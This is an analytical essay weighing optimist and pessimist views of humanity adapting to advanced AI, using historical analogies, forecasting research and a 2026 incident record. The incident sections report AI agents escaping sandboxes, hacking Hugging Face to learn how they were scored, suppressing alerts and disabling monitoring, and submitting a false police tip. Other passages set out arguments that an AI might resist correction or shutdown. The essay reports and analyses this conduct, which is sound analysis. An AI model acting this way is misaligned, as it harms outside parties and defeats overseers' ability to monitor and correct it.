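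Michael Horowitz, who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden, saw how slowly it adopted them. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he describes Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Redirecting 0.05 percent of the defence budget to it took more than 40 briefings to Congress. He concludes that a breakthrough in a company's laboratory is very different from a change in what a government can do. But he sees this slowness as a weakness, and fears that China may adopt the same breakthroughs sooner even if it reaches them later.

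The comparison with electricity has limits. Electrification required power stations, wires and new factories, while much AI software runs on computers that people already own. AI can also help engineers improve the technology itself, which electricity could not do. Anthropic's developers already use the company's AI, Claude, to help write the software for its successors. If AI takes over more of this work, it could improve and spread faster.

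Slow diffusion also protects people only from dangers that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment or a transformed army. It would not help much against an AI that was dangerous while only its makers had it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a system could do little until somebody gave it access to the outside world, so the disagreement is about how much an AI could do from inside a laboratory. Slow diffusion may also mean that governments take decades to learn how to regulate AI, because they are slow to use it themselves.

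### Weapons without aims

Yudkowsky and Soares are optimistic about most technologies, including nuclear power and genetic engineering. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they single out superintelligent AI because other technologies don't think for themselves, plan their own escape or build still more powerful technology. They agree that most past alarms were false, so it is hard to dismiss them by listing those alarms.

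An optimist can answer that armies have always had to deal with opponents who think. Tanks had no aims, but their crews and generals did, and those people changed their methods when the enemy found a defence. An AI opponent would differ because it might be more capable than the people trying to counter it and could copy itself. It also would not share human needs, and deterrence and peace treaties have worked largely because leaders on both sides wanted to live.

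An AI could come into conflict with people without being given hostile aims. Swoboda and colleagues explain the standard argument, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. Even a system built to prove theorems could therefore have a reason to resist its operators.

Cappelen and colleagues add that companies want AI workers that pursue the company's success, often at the expense of other people. They argue that humanity could survive powerful AI that was merely indifferent to it, but that companies would keep looking for AI that was more useful to them. They also cite DeepMind's list of nearly a hundred cases in which AI systems pursued something their designers had not intended. Most of the cases come from games and simulations, and the designers caught them. The list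 is good evidence that goals are hard to specify, but weak evidence that a system will resist having a wrong goal corrected.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, doubts that machines can have aims in any serious sense. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" and argues that although AI can predict and automated weapons can act, people must still decide what is worth fighting for. He also puts the chance of AI surpassing people in every area by 2041 at approximately zero, a forecast that recent progress has made hard to defend.

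Haugeland could be right that even a very capable AI wouldn't care about anything, but that would not make it safe. A chess program beats people without caring whether it wins. The danger depends on whether a system reliably steers towards an outcome people don't want, even if it doesn't care about that outcome.

### Rulers who needed people

Soldiers can refuse orders. In March 1917 troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they were supposed to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991 elite Soviet units did not carry out an assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Workers have a similar power because they can strike and governments depend on the taxes their work generates.

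Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders, their dependence on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could also secretly train systems to serve a particular person or group, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. All of this could happen with obedient AI that has no aims of its own.

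Governments could require military AI to refuse illegal orders and could divide control of it among several authorities. Would-be dictators may also have to wait for suitable weapons. Horowitz expects armies to use autonomous weapons in cities last, because targets are much harder to identify there than at sea or in open country. Coups usually depend on controlling a capital city, so they may need human soldiers for longer than other operations do, though only until the technology improves.

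People could lose their influence to AI without a coup. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. In their account, AI takes over jobs, then much of culture and administration, because it does them better or more cheaply. Firms and states no longer depend on people, so they gradually stop serving them. By the time most people object, they have little bargaining power left.

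The comparison with horses illustrates the economic part of this theory. Niall Ferguson retells Matthew Lowenstein's argument that a more intelligent species can greatly benefit a less intelligent one while it needs the other's labour, then ruin it soon after that need ends. Britain had roughly 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911. Their numbers grew as railways spread, partly because horses carried goods to and from the stations. After motor vehicles arrived, the number fell to 1.9 million by 1924, and by 1965 British farms used only 21,000.

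Economists' standard reply, which Ferguson takes from the journalist Greg Ip, is that new technology destroys some jobs but makes other workers more productive, creates new businesses and lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Technology has never by itself raised national unemployment in the United States. That record is strong, but working horses had one almost as strong in 1900, before engines replaced them.

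Seb Krier, another of the writers Ferguson discusses, argues that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a person working with an AI does even slightly better than the AI alone. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one task than at others. It gives even a less productive worker something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI could do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, a person could compete by charging 40 cents but couldn't live on that. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

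The comparison between human workers and horses is weakest on politics. Unlike horses, which never owned farms or decided whether to buy tractors, people can vote and own the companies that use AI. Retired people already live on pensions and savings that the law protects, and those protections might last after most human work had lost its value. They would be less secure if governments no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers, so the danger of coups matters even to someone unconcerned about jobs.

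Jedlička objects that the theory that people would drift into powerlessness includes many ways for the damage to feed on itself but none for society to push back. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, perhaps well before AI had the predicted effects. Early signs support him. According to Ferguson, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025. But a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist successfully while they were still needed.

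### Rivals and nuclear deterrence

Once the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb, each superpower had to consider how the other would respond. Ferguson thinks that in 2026 the United States is in a position like that of 1945–49, with a lead in AI that frightens China. He worries that China might act first, most likely against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China might do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to fight over them.

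Horowitz considers a surprise attack over AI very unlikely. A government would launch one only if it believed that reaching advanced AI was like crossing a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. He doubts all of this. AI has improved continuously, people still dispute what would count as the decisive breakthrough, and a country with any hope of catching up would usually rather wait than attack a nuclear power.

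The evidence on copying favours Horowitz for now. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely respected operating system, and Ferguson reports that the company expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. That would be much faster than the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb. However, a six-month lead would matter more if the leader could use it to automate its own research. Ding and Dafoe also give a reason to expect some rivals to stay behind, which is that a country may lack the industry to make full use of an invention. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to exploit such inventions fully. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

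AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. It might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the few missiles that survived. Weisiger thinks deterrence will hold because hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, launching missiles is easier than stopping them, and even one successful strike would be intolerable.

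A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 35 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance for each submarine, at least one survives in about one attack in ten, and it could destroy many cities. The weak point is the assumption of independence, as it was at Goldsboro. One cyberattack on the communications the submarines share could put them all out of action.

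Weisiger's argument also describes the present balance between hiding and finding, which advanced AI might change. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and argues that nuclear precedents will no longer apply. He imagines American and Chinese AI systems destroying each other in 2030, along with almost all modern technology, within hours and without directly harming anyone. He doesn't show how such systems could do this, but his story illustrates how two evenly matched rivals could still ruin everyone else.

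AI might do harm before it can find any submarines if leaders believe that it soon will. A government that fears losing its missiles might keep them ready for immediate launch or let machines decide when to fire them, which would leave less time for someone like Petrov to doubt a warning. Weisiger agrees that exaggerated beliefs about AI could cause instability. Ferguson thinks that reports of AI's role in the American attack on Iran in 2026 were almost certainly exaggerated, but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

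Yudkowsky argues that several superintelligent systems could make a deal at humanity's expense, rather than keep one another in check as some people hope. Rivalry protects a weaker party only while one of the rivals gains from protecting it. Poland's rival neighbours, for example, agreed to partition it.

### Gradual arrival and the chance to correct course

Many optimists rely on AI arriving gradually. They argue that people will pass a series of checkpoints before anything terrible can happen, and can stop at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from interviews and articles by several sceptics. Humanity could decline to build superintelligence, as the psychologist Steven Pinker advises. If somebody built it anyway, people could still keep control of its electricity and chips, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from dangerous weapons, or shut it down.

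Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade or trick people into helping it, break into networks and store copies of itself elsewhere. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but this would require people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but no leading laboratory paused.

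Their criticism of the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, because a superintelligence is assumed to be better than people at evading control. Gradual arrival would matter most in the years before superintelligence, when systems were dangerous but still made mistakes. In a comment on the forum post *The Problem*, one reader estimates that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third. The estimate is a personal judgement, but it is reasonable to expect such a period to help.

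How well people could adapt would depend on how fast they learned compared with how fast AI changed. If researchers needed a year to find and adopt a remedy, and a substantially different generation of AI appeared every six months, each remedy would arrive two generations late. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that however smoothly AI improves, people must apply lessons from failures they could survive to a situation in which failure would kill them. Gradual change can still overwhelm people, as it did when the German army entered France one battalion after another.

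Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might not conflict with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that threatened them. Humanity needs only one of these to work, so the chance of disaster is the chance that all four fail.

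If each of four ways of avoiding disaster has a 50 percent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25 percent. It falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance of working, and rises to about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. Disaster here includes a future in which people survive without meaningful control over their lives, and the figures cover thousands of years. The probabilities are illustrative and not based on measurements.

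The four safeguards could also fail for the same reason. If a race between companies prevented a ban, it would probably also leave them less time for safety work. If that lowered the chances of good alignment and reliable oversight from 50 percent to 30 percent each, the chance of disaster would almost double, from 6.25 percent to about 12 percent.

A ban might follow an accident that frightened governments into acting. Cappelen and colleagues point out that small accidents are more likely to happen but less likely to change anyone's mind, while an accident that killed half of humanity would surely change minds but might never happen. Good safety work could also prevent an accident that would have warned people. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts the research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity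 in 2040.

This possibility does not justify allowing disasters, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident may be right. They also suggest that a near-accident might be enough to prompt action. The Cuban missile crisis supports this, since it ended without nuclear war and the hotline and the first test-ban treaty still followed within a year. But societies do not respond in proportion to the harm. The accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but badly damaged the American nuclear industry, while cars kill more than a million people a year and hardly anyone proposes banning them. Gradual arrival makes warnings more likely, but they may still come too late or be ignored.

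### Observations that would settle the disputes

Three disputes are the easiest to settle because ordinary statistics provide evidence on them: how fast institutions adopt AI, whether people remain economically necessary, and whether rivals can keep up. Disputes over hidden failures and unwanted aims in AI systems require experiments on the systems themselves.

| Condition | Favourable observation | Unfavourable observation |
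|---|---|---|
| Survivable failures | Safety methods keep working through several large jumps in ability | Methods that passed every test fail on the next system |
| Visible failures | Inspectors reliably find deception that another team has trained into a model | Inspectors miss more of it as models improve |
| Time to change | Firms and armies take decades to reorganise around AI | They reorganise within a year or two of each breakthrough |
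| No aims of its own | Stronger systems accept correction more reliably | Stronger systems resist correction more often |
| Need for people | Wages hold up in work that AI can do | Wages fall while output rises |
| Rivals who can copy | Followers stay within months of the leader | The leader pulls away after automating its research |

Some of these observations could reassure people too early. The number of horses in Britain kept rising until shortly before it collapsed, and wages could do the same. No one can directly test whether humanity would survive its first serious failure with superintelligence. Researchers can check whether their methods still work after each increase in AI's abilities, but if Yudkowsky is right, they cannot safely test the increase that matters most.

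## How institutions have responded to AI so far

The evidence on how fast AI is improving and how fast companies, governments and armies are responding covers less than two years. Much of it comes from the companies that build AI.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

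The First World War lasted a little over four years. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 13 times in four years, a roughly 10,000-fold increase. Starting from 27 hours, AI would progress to tasks that take one person about 140 working years. Even in the two years that armies needed to counter early tanks, task length would increase a hundredfold.

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. The four-year rise would be about 4,500-fold if the doubling time were 10 percent longer, and about 29,000-fold if it were 10 percent shorter. At seven months, METR's 2025 estimate for the previous six years, the rise would be only about 115-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in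 every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The recent pace is therefore fairly well established for METR's kind of task, but it may not last four more years. Much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Companies also need more chips, electricity and money to keep improving their models, and any of these could run short. Even if the pace held, METR could not measure it this way for the full four years, because it cannot pay people to complete test tasks that take 140 years.

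Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI systems perform less impressively on ordinary work inside AI companies than in tests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 percent success rate, the tasks projected from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those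 OpenAI's models complete inside the company, and 41 times as long for Google's models. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be further ahead.

A long time horizon is also very different from military power. If a model completes a task half the time and its failures are independent, it will complete ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and armies need more reliability than that. They also need fuel, ammunition and factories, which do not increase when software improves. Time horizons are most informative about cyberattacks, because attackers can do nearly all of that work on a computer.

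### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could improve faster than these trends suggest if it takes over more of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

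Doubling the rate of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. She considers the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

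Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves governments and the public relying on METR's judgement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up the research but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

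Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Progress may have changed between the two statements, or he may have meant something broader than the October report measured.

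Google's October report supports the view that institutions have time to adapt, but METR's findings suggest that a rule written for one generation of models could be out of date within months. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment based on what it expected from future models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

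In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

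Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company thought they were looking for the answers to the test, while METR concluded that most of them were trying to find out how OpenAI scored it.

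OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company announced the break-in on 21 July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed its decision to slow down to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

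OpenAI also built a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. Liu also relays doubts from readers, who pointed out that outsiders could not verify the new safeguards and that a company might blame safety for a training run that was going badly. But OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's, so the delay carried a commercial risk and is less likely to have been purely a publicity exercise.

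On 20 September the monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement-learning run is safe before continuing it. Boone reports that early the next month the company disclosed a more worrying problem, that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

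On 18 November OpenAI described a larger set of safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt, and output also stops if the control system fails. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it and another before release. OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

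### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the company described these safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack "entirely foreseeable". In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

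California wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue, based on the $6.7 billion Liu reports for the second quarter of 2026. Courts may count violations very differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. The case also shows that a government can respond within four months by using existing rules, in this case those on unfair business practices and public nuisances. A court had not yet decided whether those rules fit the case.

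### Other failures and two ways to read them

Liu reports that Anthropic also disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July. In early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, said that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

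| Incident in 2026 | How the developer found out | Known harm | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July | About a week after the break-in | Five customer datasets accessed | Two-week pause in some training, new monitoring |
| Claude submits a false police tip, July | After about two months | One tip, marked as spam | Internal evaluations taken offline |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, September | Its monitors detected the access | None reported | Pause until 1 October |

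Much of this record supports optimism. OpenAI changed its methods within weeks, even though the break-in did little lasting damage. In July the company had noticed nothing for a week, but in September its monitors caught a model that had escaped its restrictions. It also let outside investigators study an embarrassing failure and publish their findings, whereas Soviet commanders left B-59's nuclear torpedo out of their report. Both companies gave up something useful by restricting internet access, since they sell agents that work online.

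A pessimist can answer that each remedy addressed the last failure and the next one had a different cause. The new monitors worked in September, but soon afterwards OpenAI found that some agents could turn monitoring off. Similarly, NORAD fixed the cause of its 1979 false alarm, but a different fault produced two more within seven months. The AI developers also decide for themselves which incidents to disclose and when it is safe to resume training.

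Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the hacking resulted from poor security, not a runaway model, and that talk of rogue AI shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Their point about responsibility is sound. Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, and companies have known how to isolate computers for decades. But poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. If they are right that the problem was ordinary carelessness, it should be easier to fix, though it isn't reassuring that companies were careless with their most capable models.

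*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests that it might be the last, because a more capable system might not get caught. That is possible, but the failures in August, September and October were warnings too.

### Governments and armies

In June 2026 the US government issued an order on reviewing advanced AI, but left participation up to the companies. Voluntary reviews can teach officials a lot about models from developers that cooperate, and the government can start them without waiting for Congress. They do the least about developers that are careless or in a hurry. A weak first measure can lead to a better one, as it did with steamboat safety. Congress required boiler inspections in 1838, but steamboats kept exploding, and many more people died before it passed a much stricter law in 1852.

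Some governments had binding rules before the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union's requirements for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The next month, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Neither set of rules prevented the break-in, although reporting rules mainly help governments learn from accidents.

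Governments also use AI themselves. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, has criticised the Pentagon for adopting it too slowly. An armed service with little experience of AI will find it harder to recognise an AI-assisted attack or to judge what a company tells it. But in a 2018 report, *Technology Roulette*, Danzig warned that armed forces competing for better technology would bring in complicated systems they could lose control of. The two warnings are compatible, because an army can be slow to buy a system and then careless in using it, so the speed of adoption is a poor measure of how well a government is adapting.

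The armies fighting in Ukraine have had to adapt quickly. Both sides learned to jam the radio links that controlled small drones. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolled behind them, which could not be jammed, and Ukraine soon built its own. Soldiers responded by hanging nets over roads. Engineers also gave some drones software that recognises a target and steers the last stretch of the flight after the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

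This is the best current example of people adapting to AI in war, and it closely fits the older pattern. A failure usually meant losing one cheap drone, and someone could still try again the next day. As with earlier weapons, adaptation also made the fighting deadlier.

American forces used AI to help select targets in the 2026 war with Iran, though perhaps less than reports suggested. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that an American unit with an AI-assisted system had used roughly 20 people to match the targeting performance of a staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Arquilla, a defence analyst who helped popularise the idea of cyberwar in the 1990s, published a critique in the magazine *Noema* in August 2026.

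Faster targeting cannot make up for a poor strategy, and it can lead to more mistakes even if the software is as accurate as the people it replaces. Suppose a staff approves 50 targets a day and 1 percent of them are mistakes, such as a school that used to be a barracks. That is one mistake every two days. If AI lets the same staff approve 1,000 targets a day with the same error rate, it will make ten mistakes a day and have much less time to check each target. Commanders can use the time they save to check targets more carefully, but in a war they are under pressure to attack more targets instead.

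### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, roughly an eightfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes.

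The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This partly supports the optimist, since defenders already know what works and do not need thirteen years to invent it. But they still have to put it into practice, and a hospital or town council that has put off software updates for years may not be able to catch up in a few weeks. An attacker with cheap agents can try thousands of such places to find the ones that are still vulnerable.

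Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Attackers may gain first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The figures from autumn 2026 fit the early part of that pattern, but they also fit a lasting advantage for attackers, and a few months of data is too little to distinguish between them.

### Eighty incidents without a catastrophe

The 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint caused no known catastrophe. If each had carried an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance of 80 passing without a catastrophe would still have been 45 percent. With a 2 percent risk each, it would have been 20 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence that most failures of this kind do not end in disaster, but it cannot rule out a risk that would be intolerable if such failures kept happening.

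Even that calculation gives every incident equal weight, although a later model that escaped from a sandbox might do far more harm than an earlier one. The list also includes only failures that somebody noticed. If models get better at concealing failures, the number of reported incidents could fall while the danger grows.

Pessimists can also misread the count of failures. Companies ran far more agents in 2026 than in 2025 and watched them more closely, so they would have found more failures even if each agent had become safer. To measure the trend, researchers would need the number of serious failures per hour of agent activity, measured with the same tests as the models changed. They would also need access to incidents that companies chose not to publish.

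It is too early to say whether the responses worked. By 5 December 2026, OpenAI's latest safeguards had been public for only 17 days, and nobody outside the company had had time to find out how well they would work on its next model.

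## How well experts and historical analogies have predicted

Nobody can yet check whether society will adapt to advanced AI, so people compare it with earlier cases or ask experts. Researchers have tested both approaches on questions whose answers are already known.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people tend to think of one past case that supports their forecast and then stop looking. They cite an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved for Eastport, Maine, where officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British oil port. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that the port had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war may also be too short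 a record to prove safety.

For their experiment, Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. Most were disputes over pay, jobs or business deals, but one involved two countries that had moved troops to their border because of a dam. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted how each was like and unlike the conflict, and scored its similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked which of the possible outcomes was closest to what had happened in each case. The researchers then used the outcome marked for the highest-scoring case as the forecast, even if the expert expected something else.

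One expert, for example, rated how similar a hostile bid for a telephone company was to three other cases: a bank takeover (8 out of 10), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast was therefore based on the bank takeover, and it was that the bid would succeed at about the original price.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
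| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Expert listed only one analogy | 38% |
| Expert listed two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who had worked on conflicts for longer did no better, and neither did those who discussed the problem with others. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those forecasts were right, while the researchers' rule would have got 45 percent right. Green said in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* that unaided expert forecasts "lead people into false confidence".

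The study supports reasoning from history if people compare several cases carefully. But it covers only eight conflicts, the 60 percent figure comes from 23 forecasts, and even those experts were wrong 40 percent of the time. Nobody has direct experience of anything very close to advanced AI.

The procedure also cannot correct for a list of cases that all ended the same way. If an expert lists machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons, the forecast will be that humanity survives, whatever the similarity scores. If the expert adds the farm horses that engines replaced, the forecast depends on whether AI seems more like those weapons or more like the engines, which optimists and pessimists already disagree about. Even a perfect choice of cases would give only the most likely outcome, so the method can't settle whether it is reasonable to fear a 10 percent chance of extinction.

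### Analogies in the Vietnam decisions

Leaders rarely compare cases so carefully. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that historical comparisons shaped their decisions as well as helping to justify them to the public, because officials used the comparisons to work out what kind of conflict they faced, how much was at stake and whether a policy would succeed.

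The Korean War was an especially influential analogy. In 1950 the United States had sent troops to defend South Korea against a communist invasion from the north, and South Korea survived. If Vietnam was the same kind of war, intervention was necessary and would probably work. Korea also showed the risk of provoking China, which had entered that war when American forces approached its border. In Khong's account, this helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually instead of attacking North Vietnam with full force. Officials also recalled the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia but still had to fight him a year later.

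George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost their war against Vietnamese communists after the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, by then Johnson's national security adviser, replied that France had been a divided colonial power fighting an unpopular war. In July 1965 Johnson announced that he would raise American forces in Vietnam to 125,000. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later.

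The officials may have understood Korea correctly. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the Korean conflict, while the one in Vietnam had local roots that Washington overlooked. The officials therefore went wrong in Vietnam by applying a lesson that was correct for Korea, as Allied commanders did in 1940 by applying the lesson of the trenches.

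Khong examined decisions that turned out badly, so his book cannot show how often analogies mislead. Analogies can also help, as when a history of how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914 made Kennedy more cautious during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But leaders can usually find a precedent for either choice. Jeffrey Record considers Munich and Vietnam perhaps the two most influential analogies in American foreign policy, and Munich supports using force early while Vietnam supports staying out.

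### The persuasion tournament of 2022

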